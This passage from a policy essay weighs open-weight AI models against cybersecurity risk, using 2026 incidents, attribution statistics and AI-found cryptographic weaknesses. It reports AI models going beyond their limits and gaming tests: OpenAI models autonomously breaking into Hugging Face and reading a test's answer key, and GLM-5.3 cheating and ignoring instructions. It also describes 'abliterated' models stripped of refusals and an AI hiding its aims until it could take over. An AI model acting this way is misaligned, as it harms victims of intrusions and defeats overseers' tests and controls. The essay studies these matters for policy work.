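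Seger and colleagues accept that openness has served most software well, but they think released model weights are different. A maintainer can usually fix a flaw in an open-source program, and users want the patch because the flaw endangers them. It is harder to find the cause of a model's dangerous answer, and a safety update often removes an ability, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

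Ordinary users neglect updates too, as the many outdated PHP servers show. But an attacker loses nothing by keeping an old copy of a model, and the harm falls on other people. The letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

The comparison with open-source software fits the programs around a model better than the model itself. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* announced a group that will share tools such as harnesses, identity checks for AI agents and systems for finding flaws. Engineers can read and correct these programs like any other code. A company could also publish them without releasing the weights of its strongest model.

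### Research that needs the weights

Lambert told the newsletter Turing Post that open models are "the engine for the next ten years of AI research". How much access a researcher needs depends on the work. The table draws mainly on Seger and colleagues and on Kapoor and colleagues.

| Research | Access needed | Possible without publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what a model can do | Sending it requests | Usually, through an ordinary interface |
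| Studying how further training changes it | Fine-tuning | Partly, if the developer allows enough freedom |
| *Interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings | Reading and changing its internal values | Only with nearly full access |
| Repeating an earlier experiment | The same version of the model | Only while the developer keeps it available |

The last row is a practical problem, because companies regularly retire closed models. Safeguards can also get in the way of research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and so needed a model without safety filters. Lambert says Z.ai seemed keen to exploit a view of Anthropic as "anti open-science", which arose because Anthropic had silently applied safeguards to AI researchers.

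Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but Moonshot's hosting limited what testers could do with Kimi K3 before its weights came out. Outsiders can't tell from the weights alone whether a developer trained on the benchmark questions. Kapoor and colleagues say they need information about the training data for that. AISI's private tasks also help with this problem, and they work for closed models too.

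#### Access without publication

Seger and colleagues propose giving selected researchers more access while keeping the weights from the public. A developer could offer a *research API*, an interface that lets trusted researchers fine-tune a model more freely than customers can. The developer could also let vetted groups download the weights, though each extra copy could leak, as Meta's Llama weights did.

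Another option is to reward outsiders who report safety failures. In an early trial, OpenAI offered $20,000 in API credits and received more than 1,500 submissions, but these revealed few problems that its own testers had not already noticed.

All of this leaves the developer in charge of who gets access. The developer may favour friendly researchers or permit only the experiments it likes, which Seger and colleagues call "independence by permissions". In 2023 they suggested that a separate body decide instead, and named the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce as a candidate. The taskforce later became AISI, which now tests closed models before and after release. This testing is good evidence that a government can check a company's claims without the weights being public, but it does less for a doctoral student who wants to try an unusual idea.

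Much academic work doesn't need the newest model. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought interpretability techniques were still too immature for the largest models, and outside researchers often lack the computers to run those models. A delay of a few months before each open release would therefore hinder research much less than a permanent ban.

### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

Users can run an open model on their own machines, so they don't have to send sensitive data to another company. Kapoor and colleagues say this matters in fields such as healthcare and finance. In July 2026 it mattered to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

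Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. The attacker then stole passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. An autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack in tens of thousands of small actions. Hugging Face's own AI monitoring detected the intrusion.

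The security team wanted to use AI to read a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the attacker had done. It first tried leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code.

The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials left the company's systems.

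Kapoor and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a developer would struggle to tell legitimate searches for flaws from malicious ones, because both involve the same requests. GLM-5.2 refused few security tasks, which made it useful to Hugging Face but also worried CAISI.

#### What follows from the case

The case became a favourite example among supporters of open weights, and Nvidia cites it as a reminder that defenders need "open, frontier agentic systems". GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job even though it was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. The case is therefore strong evidence for keeping a capable open model available, but weaker evidence for publishing the most capable one immediately. If every developer had delayed its next open release by six months, Hugging Face could still have used GLM-5.2.

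Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it did not know which model was responsible. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's models, which had broken in and read the answer key to a test called ExploitGym. The attack therefore did not depend on open weights, and keeping weights closed doesn't protect the public from a developer that loses control of its own model.

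Vetted access, such as OpenAI's tiers for verified defenders, might have solved part of the problem. An organisation would have to apply in advance to avoid filling in identity forms during a break-in. Even with access, it would have to send stolen credentials to an outside company, which it could avoid by hosting a model locally.

Running a model locally also takes preparation. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's post asked whether a small company without a powerful server could do the same. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark desktop computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2. Many businesses could afford that, but they would need someone who knows how to set it up.

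### Cost and concentration of power

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let other organisations build on that work without paying for it again. Even Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, took 3.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, which Kapoor and colleagues price at about 6 million dollars. Hosting companies can also compete to run the same open model, which pushes prices down. Lambert expected GLM-5.2 to put serious pressure on Anthropic's prices, and he thinks the wide spread of cheap AI is good for the economy.

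In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Huang similarly said that "open-source models that are excellent should be used" and that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese ones.

He also has a commercial interest. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Microsoft's position has changed as well. According to Defense One (2026), its chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised closed models in 2024 because developers could test them thoroughly before release. None of this makes the arguments wrong, and Artzi, though scathing about the motives, still thinks a variety of models could reduce the concentration of power.

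Lambert worries most about concentration of power. He wrote in June that if governments ban open models while one or two companies' closed models become 10 or 100 times better, "we will have bigger problems on our hands". Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a company controlling access to the best models can start to see itself as their governor. He accepts that many of the people in charge are thoughtful, but argues that their good intentions don't amount to a system of governance.

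When Fable was unavailable for 19 days in June, customers had no copy to fall back on. Closed release makes it possible to withdraw a dangerous model, but it also leaves customers at risk of losing a useful model they depend on.

Kapoor and colleagues add that if many products rely on one model, they may all fail in the same way. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected a huge number of computers because many used similar processors. Open models are easier to customise, so products built on them may differ more. Users can also decide what a model should refuse, instead of accepting one company's rules.

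Openness spreads some kinds of power much better than others. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that it will make the chip market less concentrated. Seger and colleagues note that a company can use outsiders' improvements to its open model in its own products and hire the people who made those improvements. Open weights also give the general public little say over AI. To give the public more say, Seger and colleagues would rely on regulation by democratic governments and on public participation in companies' major decisions.

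Willison (2026) observed in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic did not sign the July letter, though OpenAI later did. In Anthropic's reply, chief executive Dario Amodei denied seeking a ban on open weights. He called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and doubted that wide access would always favour defenders.

### Who is outside the restricted programmes

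Project Glasswing had about 200 organisations and did not include most of the world's software maintainers, hospitals and governments. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Lambert (2026) warned in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a broad policy against open weights could itself weaken cybersecurity.

Outsiders can sometimes benefit from a model without having access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system that designs drugs but could also design poisons. A few trusted people could run it and share the medicines with everyone. Likewise, if a Glasswing partner finds and fixes a flaw in Linux, a hospital outside the programme also gets the patch. Such sharing works best for widely used software.

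#### Small maintainers

A small library maintained by a volunteer may not be important enough for a partner to examine. Anthropic's OSS Scanner is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports, which excludes some of the maintainers who need the most help. OpenAI's Patch the Planet supplies engineers too, but it began with only 19 projects.

Such a volunteer could use an open-weight model to search for flaws without anyone's permission, and hosting companies sell access to these models cheaply. The volunteer would still have to check the results and write the fixes in their spare time, so a paid engineer would help many maintainers more than a better model would.

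#### Hospitals

A hospital writes little of its own software, so it mostly needs other people's patches and the staff to install them. If attackers broke into its systems, though, it could face the same difficulty as Hugging Face, and its logs could contain patient records as well as credentials. It might not be allowed to send those logs to a hosted model, even one that would analyze them.

Few hospitals could run a model as large as GLM-5.3 themselves. A shared service could run an open model for a whole region under the health system's own privacy rules. Such a service could also provide vetted access to a closed model, so the developer would need to check one organisation instead of hundreds.

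#### Poorer countries

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk exclusion from the benefits of AI. It also finds that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the extra risk, on the condition that the models are "not capable enough to be dangerous". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites this passage in its case for openness but omits the condition, although it deals with the most capable open models.

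Restricted access also depends on the government of the developer's country. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5, and the first organisations to get it back were American. A health ministry in a poorer country could pass every identity check and still lose access overnight. If it relies on software that a local contractor wrote, no foreign programme is likely to have scanned that code. An open model would let the ministry's engineers scan it themselves, if they could pay for the computing. Attackers could use the same model against the ministry, which may have fewer people to fix the flaws that either side finds.

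## What happened once open models reached the restricted level

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August 2026, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Before then, the public could not download a model with similar hacking skills, so the months that followed are a first, imperfect test of the warnings people gave in April.

### What people warned of in April

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview. A day earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, because attackers with the model would have new exploits for nearly all the world's software. Anthropic was more guarded, saying that it expected such abilities to spread soon and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Lambert later collected these statements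 to check whether anyone had really predicted a catastrophe.

Wiblin and Mowshowitz were writing about the situation in April, when maintainers had fixed few of the flaws Mythos Preview could find. GLM-5.3 came out after almost five months of repairs, so a lack of serious attacks in September would not prove them wrong. Anthropic's warning applies better to the later events because it was about other developers catching up, but its wording, "could be severe", is compatible with almost any outcome.

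In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected attackers to exploit known but unpatched flaws in widely used software more often over the following months, which would raise the risk of large disruptions and data breaches in critical infrastructure. This forecast is the easiest to check, since anyone with a good monthly count of exploited flaws could test it.

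In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) expected less trouble, arguing that defenders have more people and chips than attackers and can check software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so they may have less to gain from AI. Criminals had also had AI tools for tricking people for several years without completely changing how they worked.

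Yet Saxe's other post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, warns about an open model. It describes criminals managing teams of AI agents that break into a network, stay there and spread. Saxe argues that no single task holds most criminal groups back, but that an agent that helps with many tasks could still change their work a great deal. The two posts are compatible because a gang can run an open model in private, while the developer of a closed model can monitor its customers and ban them.

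If Saxe is right about how criminals would use such models, each gang might harm more victims without the internet suddenly collapsing, so people watching for a disaster could miss the damage.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos

The events of the autumn are a fair test only if GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. They concluded that its weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious users, and that defenders could benefit from the model too. Their simulated tests measured what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3, not how many attackers use it.

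Like Anthropic, CAISI had rated the model highly. In an assessment published on 17 September, it judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model in cybersecurity.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, put GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still behind the leading models. Completing an attack at least once is a lenient standard, because a model that needs many attempts gives defenders many chances to notice it.

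Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, show that GLM-5.3 is clearly behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5. The gap between GLM-5.3 and the older Mythos Preview is probably smaller.

In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec (2026) describes this as cheating in the headline *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. This could be a nuisance for criminals, who need a tool that stays quiet when told to. Testers also have reason to check how a model got its answers before they trust a high score.

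Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, would make a better test. But Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, so it can't have contributed to anything that happened in October unless attackers used it through Moonshot's own interface.

### Lambert's claim and his second thoughts

On 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert published *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought a leak would have caused more security incidents and been bad for society, but he expected it to accelerate existing trends rather than cause a sudden jump in risk.

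His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he believed had crossed the same threshold. Its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to him to have changed. He thought that people who warned about open models had in effect made a testable prediction that these models would soon cripple the world's computer systems, and that they were "set up to be wrong".

Thirty-nine days is a short test period, since even WannaCry, which used a known flaw, came 59 days after that flaw was patched. Lambert also used events in September to judge what would have happened in April, although defenders had spent the months in between patching software.

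A rush of critical flaws then appeared in PHP, the code-hosting software GitLab and other widely used programs, and some people called it "Black October". On 30 October Lambert asked whether he had been wrong. He largely stood by the earlier post but was "nervous about it", and noted that he is not a security expert.

He mainly regretted using the word "fine". He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and whether that seemed fine or alarming might depend on whether someone had already expected a rough period. He gave more credit to people who had calmly predicted instability. He noted that the chaos had so far mostly affected people who run large digital services, though that could change.

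Lambert is partly retreating from a position he reached only recently. In April he called a Mythos-level open model a more nuanced case than earlier scares about open weights. He wrote that fears about GPT-4 had been more hypothetical, whereas anyone could see that computer systems were vulnerable to attack. He added that much depended on what Mythos could really do and on the state of the software it would be used against.

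When readers objected that leading AI researchers never promised a true disaster, Lambert replied in October that it also matters how the public and the US government understood them. That is a reasonable complaint about how alarming language affects policy, but it is a poor way to judge a forecast, because Anthropic can't be held to a prediction that its readers attributed to it.

He also used Epoch AI's attack on Firefox to show that an exploit alone does no harm, since the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious page. But criminals have plenty of practice at that. They email links and take over ordinary websites, and the PHP flaws made those takeovers easier.

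### Sorting the October incidents

Some of the October events were flaws that defenders found, and others were attacks. For the attacks, it also matters whether the attackers used AI and, if so, which model. The table sorts the main cases from Lambert's and Mowshowitz's accounts.

| Kind of evidence | Cases from October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed, or found in authorised tests | PHP2Shell; GitLab; a test in which security specialists got into Anthropic's Slack |
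| Attacks or suspected attacks | Attempts to exploit PHP from 17 October; attacks on the Internet Archive; a ransom demand to the company GMO; a suspected theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance |
| Attacks with a known link to AI | None among these cases |
| Attacks with a known link to an open-weight model | None among these cases |

#### Flaws found by defenders

GLM-5.3 can't have caused the discovery of the PHP flaws. By 11 August, 17 days before Z.ai published the weights, Calif had shown that it could exploit PHP using a closed OpenAI model. Black October therefore resulted partly from defenders' work over the summer, which became public only once fixes were ready, so the number of disclosed flaws can rise sharply without any rise in attacks.

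In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged on 29 October that there had been no major damage because most of the important hacks so far had come from people testing security, but he did not expect that to last. The hack that scared him most was the break-in to Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging service, which testers entered through flaws in other companies' products.

Ordinary users noticed the PHP flaws even without a successful attack. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sites that closed or restricted themselves while they waited for the fix. The forum 4chan stopped accepting posts, Something Awful shut its forums, and the bookmarking service Pinboard went offline. The owners chose to do this because of the flaws, so the disruption should not count as damage by attackers.

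#### Attacks

The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, came under attack soon after the PHP announcement and went offline. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said 21 hours later that the site was running again. Staff had used Claude to write fixes for the archive's older versions of PHP, then tested them with simulated attacks run by models on the archive's own machines.

Kahle's account is the clearest sign that open models were used in the PHP episode, since a model that an organisation runs itself is nearly always open. These models helped the defenders, which fits Z.ai's argument when it announced GLM-5.3 that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong tools too. Kahle did not name the local models, so they may not have included GLM-5.3.

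In another episode, a skilled team needed little help to find the flaws. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard said that one of the original researchers told his company on a Friday that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the same problem with its own harness, a frontier model and a basic instruction to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The hint mattered because it told the team which program to search. An attacker who heard a similar rumour might have done the same, perhaps even with an open model. This could explain the attempt Amazon recorded on 17 October, but the attackers may equally have found the flaw by hand.

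Binance may have suffered the largest losses. The exchange paused withdrawals at the end of October because hackers seemed to have stolen billions in cryptocurrency. Lambert is reluctant to draw conclusions from the case, because thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them. The ransom demand at GMO, which refused to pay, is also weak evidence of anything new, because ransom demands are an old crime.

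### Why the model behind an attack is hard to identify

The empty rows in the table do not show that attackers avoided AI, because victims usually see only the results of an attack, such as stolen passwords or unusual network traffic. The same exploit can come from a person, a closed model or an open one.

Even unusually good records may not show whose models were used in an attack. Hugging Face could tell from its logs that an AI system had carried out the July break-in, but not that the models were OpenAI's.

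Developers of closed models can sometimes identify an attack from their own records. Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies who misused Claude, including a spying campaign largely run by AI. Nobody has such records when attackers run an open model themselves because, as AISI points out, people can run copies on private systems that no one monitors.

This skews the public record. Suppose a share $q$ of AI-assisted attacks uses open models. Investigators identify the model in a share $d_o$ of those attacks, and in a share $d_c$ of attacks with closed models. Among the attacks whose model is known, the share with an open model is then

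$$\frac{q\,d_o}{q\,d_o + (1-q)\,d_c}$$

If 90 percent of the attacks use open models, and investigators identify 1 percent of those but 30 percent of the others, open models will account for only 23 percent of the known cases. If there are only a few dozen attacks, there might well be no known case involving an open model.

Saxe expects serious attackers to avoid closed models, where dedicated teams watch for them. If so, $q$ is high and the bias is large.

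In June, users of Russian-language forums discussed how to misuse GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These discussions are some evidence of intent, though they are not attacks. Similar talk after the release of GPT-2 seems to have come to little, but such talk deserves more attention now because GLM-5.2 is far more useful to a hacker.

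Many users can't run a large open model themselves, so they pay a hosting company to do it. These companies receive their customers' requests, so in principle they could spot some attacks. Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, links to two services, abliteration.ai and Morph, that offer "abliterated" models, which have been modified to remove their refusals. Morph's is a version of DeepSeek. Companies that sell such models may not want to look for attacks, and attackers can avoid hosting services by renting servers and running a model themselves.

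### How long harm takes to appear

An attacker who downloads a model still has to set it up, choose targets and break in. The victim has to notice, and then someone has to make the attack public. Suppose these steps take 30 days for preparation, 14 for the break-in, 60 until the victim notices and 30 until the news comes out. An attacker who started on the day Z.ai published GLM-5.3 would then appear in the public record after

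$$30 + 14 + 60 + 30 = 134 \text{ days}$$

That is 9 January 2027, three months after Lambert's first post. The figures are invented, but none of them is extreme.

How soon attacks become known depends on the type of crime. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to demand payment, so their attacks should appear within weeks, while spies try to stay hidden, possibly for years. The lack of a large wave of extortion by the end of October is therefore real evidence, but the lack of known spying cases is very weak evidence.

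Moderate increases are also hard to see. Imagine that the world has 500 serious incidents in a typical month, and that the number varies randomly from month to month with a standard deviation of 50. If open models add 50 incidents a month, the standard error of an average over $n$ months is

$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{n}}$$

After two months this is 35, so an increase of 50 could easily be due to chance. After four months it is 25, and the same increase is harder to attribute to chance. These figures hold only if the months are independent and investigators count incidents the same way throughout, which they may not do when AI suddenly gets a lot of attention.

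A tenfold increase would be obvious at once, so the evidence up to the end of October counts against the idea that the internet would quickly break down once criminals could download such a model. The evidence can't rule out a 10% increase, which would still mean a lot of victims.

### What an open release in April would have done

Nobody can rerun April with the weights public, but several things that did happen give some idea of the result.

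In April, OpenAI put GPT-5.5, a model nearly equal to Mythos Preview, on general sale, and no disaster followed. Skeptics often cite GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI discusses in its review of the Mythos evidence. The example is weaker support for Lambert's position than it seems, because criminals who feared losing an account or being reported had good reason to avoid a model with filters and monitoring.

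GLM-5.3 had no such controls, which makes it the better comparison, but defenders had already had their head start. Let $h$ be the monthly harm that a Mythos-level open model would have caused in April, and let $s$ be the share of that harm that preparation had prevented by the autumn. Observers in the autumn then see $(1-s)h$. To get back to April, they have to calculate

$$h = \frac{\text{harm observed in the autumn}}{1-s}$$

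If preparation prevented a fifth of the harm, April would have been 1.25 times as bad as the autumn, and Lambert's inference would be nearly right. If preparation prevented nine-tenths of the harm, April would have been ten times as bad.

If open-source maintainers worked at a steady pace between May and November, they had patched roughly 400 of Anthropic's reported flaws by the end of August. That is a small part of the total, so $s$ may be low for their software. But large companies fixed their own products much faster, so $s$ could be high for the browsers and operating systems that most people use.

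This is awkward for critics who think Project Glasswing repaired too little to matter, because it gives them a reason to agree with Lambert that April would have looked much like the autumn. Anyone who thinks the project prevented a catastrophe has to reject his inference. Mowshowitz leans towards thinking it did, at least for PHP. He compares the PHP case to the Y2K bug, which programmers feared would crash computers on 1 January 2000, but which did little damage because people had spent years fixing it.

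The formula leaves out two differences between April and August. GLM-5.3 is probably somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, so judging by the autumn understates the danger of an April release. But an April release would also have given the stronger model to every defender, including those outside the restricted programme, and they might have worked faster in an emergency.

Attackers also already had capable open models in April. According to an article in Lawfare, an independent evaluation had found that the open model Kimi 2.5, released in January, was competitive with leading closed models on structured security tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Security researchers were also getting better at using open models to find bugs. The article concludes that this progress makes it largely pointless to restrict Mythos. That would follow if the restriction had been meant to last,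 but Project Glasswing was a plan to make good use of a few months, and a temporary delay is still worth having.

#### Whether society could recover from a mistake

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* distinguishes dangers that society has to prevent in advance from those it can deal with as they appear. A superintelligent AI that wanted to take over would hide its intentions until it could win, so waiting for evidence would be fatal. Criminals who hack people with open models would cause billions of dollars in damage, but society could see the damage and respond.

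On this view, an open release in April would have been a damaging mistake that the world could survive, which is close to what Lambert means by "fine". The argument works well for extortion and theft, but less well for a state that gains access to power stations, because such a state would hide until it was ready to act. Governments could have responded by restricting the next model and paying for faster repairs, but they could not have recalled the copies of Mythos Preview that people had already downloaded.

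### Which data would settle the dispute

The limited damage up to the end of October has at least four possible explanations. They lead to different predictions, so researchers could use better records to tell them apart.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Such models add little to what attackers could already do | Attacks stay on their earlier trend, even against software that no defender had scanned | Monthly counts of successful break-ins, starting well before April 2026 |
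| The head start worked | Attackers succeed less often against software that Glasswing partners had scanned and fixed | Lists of scanned programs with the dates of their fixes, matched with exploited flaws |
| The harm is hidden or late | Investigators in 2027 find many break-ins that began in autumn 2026 | The date each intrusion began, as well as the date it became public |
| GLM-5.3 was not good enough | Damage rises after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | The same monthly counts, compared before and after 4 November |

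Comparing scanned with unscanned software is probably the most useful approach, because both groups face the same attackers at the same time. Mosk used a similar design to measure how early access changed the number of flaws that companies disclosed. Using it to count attacks would take more care, because Project Glasswing chose the most important software, which attackers also prefer. A researcher would have to compare how the two groups' attack rates changed after April, not just the rates themselves.

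Anthropic has most of the list of scanned programs but keeps much of it private while flaws remain unpatched. It could give the list to a trusted group of researchers now, or publish it with dates once the disclosure periods end.

Counts of break-ins would have to come from insurers and from companies that investigate attacks, such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft. For each case, they could record whether the intruder behaved like an AI agent, taking thousands of small actions faster than a person could, and whether any instructions or model files remained on the machines the attacker had used. They could also record when they looked for such signs and found none. Otherwise, a low monthly count could mean either that there were few AI attacks or that few investigators checked for them.

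## Biology and cryptography, where repair takes years

PHP's developers took 71 days to fix its critical flaws, which was slow for a software patch. Some other hazards take years to remedy, so a patching window of seven months, the most that defenders had after Mythos Preview, covers only the start of the work.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. They did not name any algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public.

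The claim doesn't rest on the companies' word alone. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already issued a warning on 2 December. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

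The warnings concern *public-key cryptography*, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, such as factoring very large numbers. A big enough quantum computer could solve the most common ones, so in 2024 the US standards agency NIST published replacements known as *post-quantum* standards. These use different mathematics, and the two companies say the new weaknesses don't affect them. Both companies had planned to switch to the new standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

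Outsiders tried to guess from the NSA's advisory which algorithms were weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of today's web traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The NSA had told organisations to look for these curves in their systems, but still accepted a larger curve and the older RSA method. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA had already preferred the larger curve and RSA in earlier guidance. Attackers can draw the same inferences as Valsorda, so they can learn where to look even from a warning without details.

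A practical attack on encryption may still be some time away. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Anthropic has been more open about attacks that nobody can use yet. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither attack affected any system in production. On 30 November, the company published a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind the new cryptographic standards. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer larger than the universe.

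### Why replacing an algorithm takes longer than patching a program

Both ends of an encrypted connection must support a new algorithm before either can use it, whereas a user who patches a flaw in Firefox protects that copy whatever other people do.

GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade* (2026) reports that 73 percent of human connections to Cloudflare's network already use post-quantum methods to agree on a key. But those connections still use older methods to prove the website's identity, and the link between Cloudflare and the website's own server may also lack post-quantum protection.

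#### Recorded traffic

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once an attack becomes available. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries are already doing this. Upgrading the encryption protects later messages but not those already recorded.

This makes the test for repairing in time stricter. Let $S$ be the number of years a message must stay secret. A message sent just before the upgrade finishes, at time $R$, has to stay secret until $R + S$. If $L$ is the time until attackers can use the attack, all messages are safe only if

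$$R + S < L$$

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed this rule for quantum computers, but it applies equally well to an attack found by AI. If an organisation takes one year to upgrade and its messages must stay secret for ten, it needs a window of more than eleven years. According to SMBlog, the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, while few people would care if someone read about their Amazon purchases that far in the future. Delaying a model's release by several months makes almost no difference for the longest-lived secrets.

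#### Forged identities

A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a trusted organisation. Browsers keep a list of these organisations' keys, called *roots*. If attackers can forge signatures under an old root, the browser has to stop trusting it, even if a new root has been added to the list. The browser then loses access to every website that still depends on the old root.

If a browser's user needs $n$ websites, and website $i$ switches at time $R_i$, the browser can safely drop the old root only at

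$$R = \max(R_1, R_2, \ldots, R_n)$$

If 99 of 100 websites switch within a year and the last takes five years, an attacker could impersonate any of them until the last one switches, including those that upgraded promptly. In ordinary patching, 99 percent of users would be safe after the first year.

#### Old equipment and long habits

Some devices check their updates with an algorithm built into the hardware. Hurst advises buyers to ask how a supplier would change it, since that may require replacing the circuit board. Equipment bought now may run for twenty years.

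Hurst uses DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the system that translates website names into addresses, as an example of how slowly such changes happen. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009. Nearly 17 years later, a public scan still shows federal domains without it.

Choosing a replacement takes time as well. SMBlog recounts how the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. In 2015 the agency told those who had not yet moved to save their money and wait for quantum-resistant algorithms. NIST finished the first standards for those algorithms in 2024. If AI had found the new weaknesses in 2015, defenders would have spent years choosing a replacement before they could start installing it.

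### The deadlines compared with a seven-month window

The table shows the time from the NSA's warning on 2 December 2026 to several organisations' deadlines. The Cloudflare date comes from Cloudflare (2026), the Google and US government dates from *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), and the British date from Hurst.

| Who has to switch | Deadline | Time from the warning |
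|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| Cloudflare | End of 2027 | 13 months |
| Google | 2029 | 2 to 3 years |
| US federal government | 2030, moved forward from 2035 | 3 to 4 years |
| Most important British systems | 1 January 2031 | 4 years |

A window of 211 days, the longest estimate for Mythos Preview, would close on 1 July 2027. Only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the organisations in the table, would reach their deadlines by then, and only just. Another six months would add Cloudflare, but no others would reach their deadlines until 2029.

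These organisations also have far more money and staff than most. A small company mostly has to wait for its suppliers, though it may get the upgrade automatically when they finish.

It is unclear when the window for patching opened. VandeHei says the laboratories and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, so a few organisations had longer to prepare. It is also unclear when the window will close. Such an attack is mathematics, so somebody who steals a description of it doesn't need the model that found it. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too, though the two companies have not said whether they found the same ones. However, if the attack needs a great deal of computing power, most criminals will have to wait even after the method becomes public.

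### The request to pause the research

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request for a pause but could not establish whether every laboratory had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

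In their joint statement, the companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also say they are adding safeguards to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement does not mention a pause.

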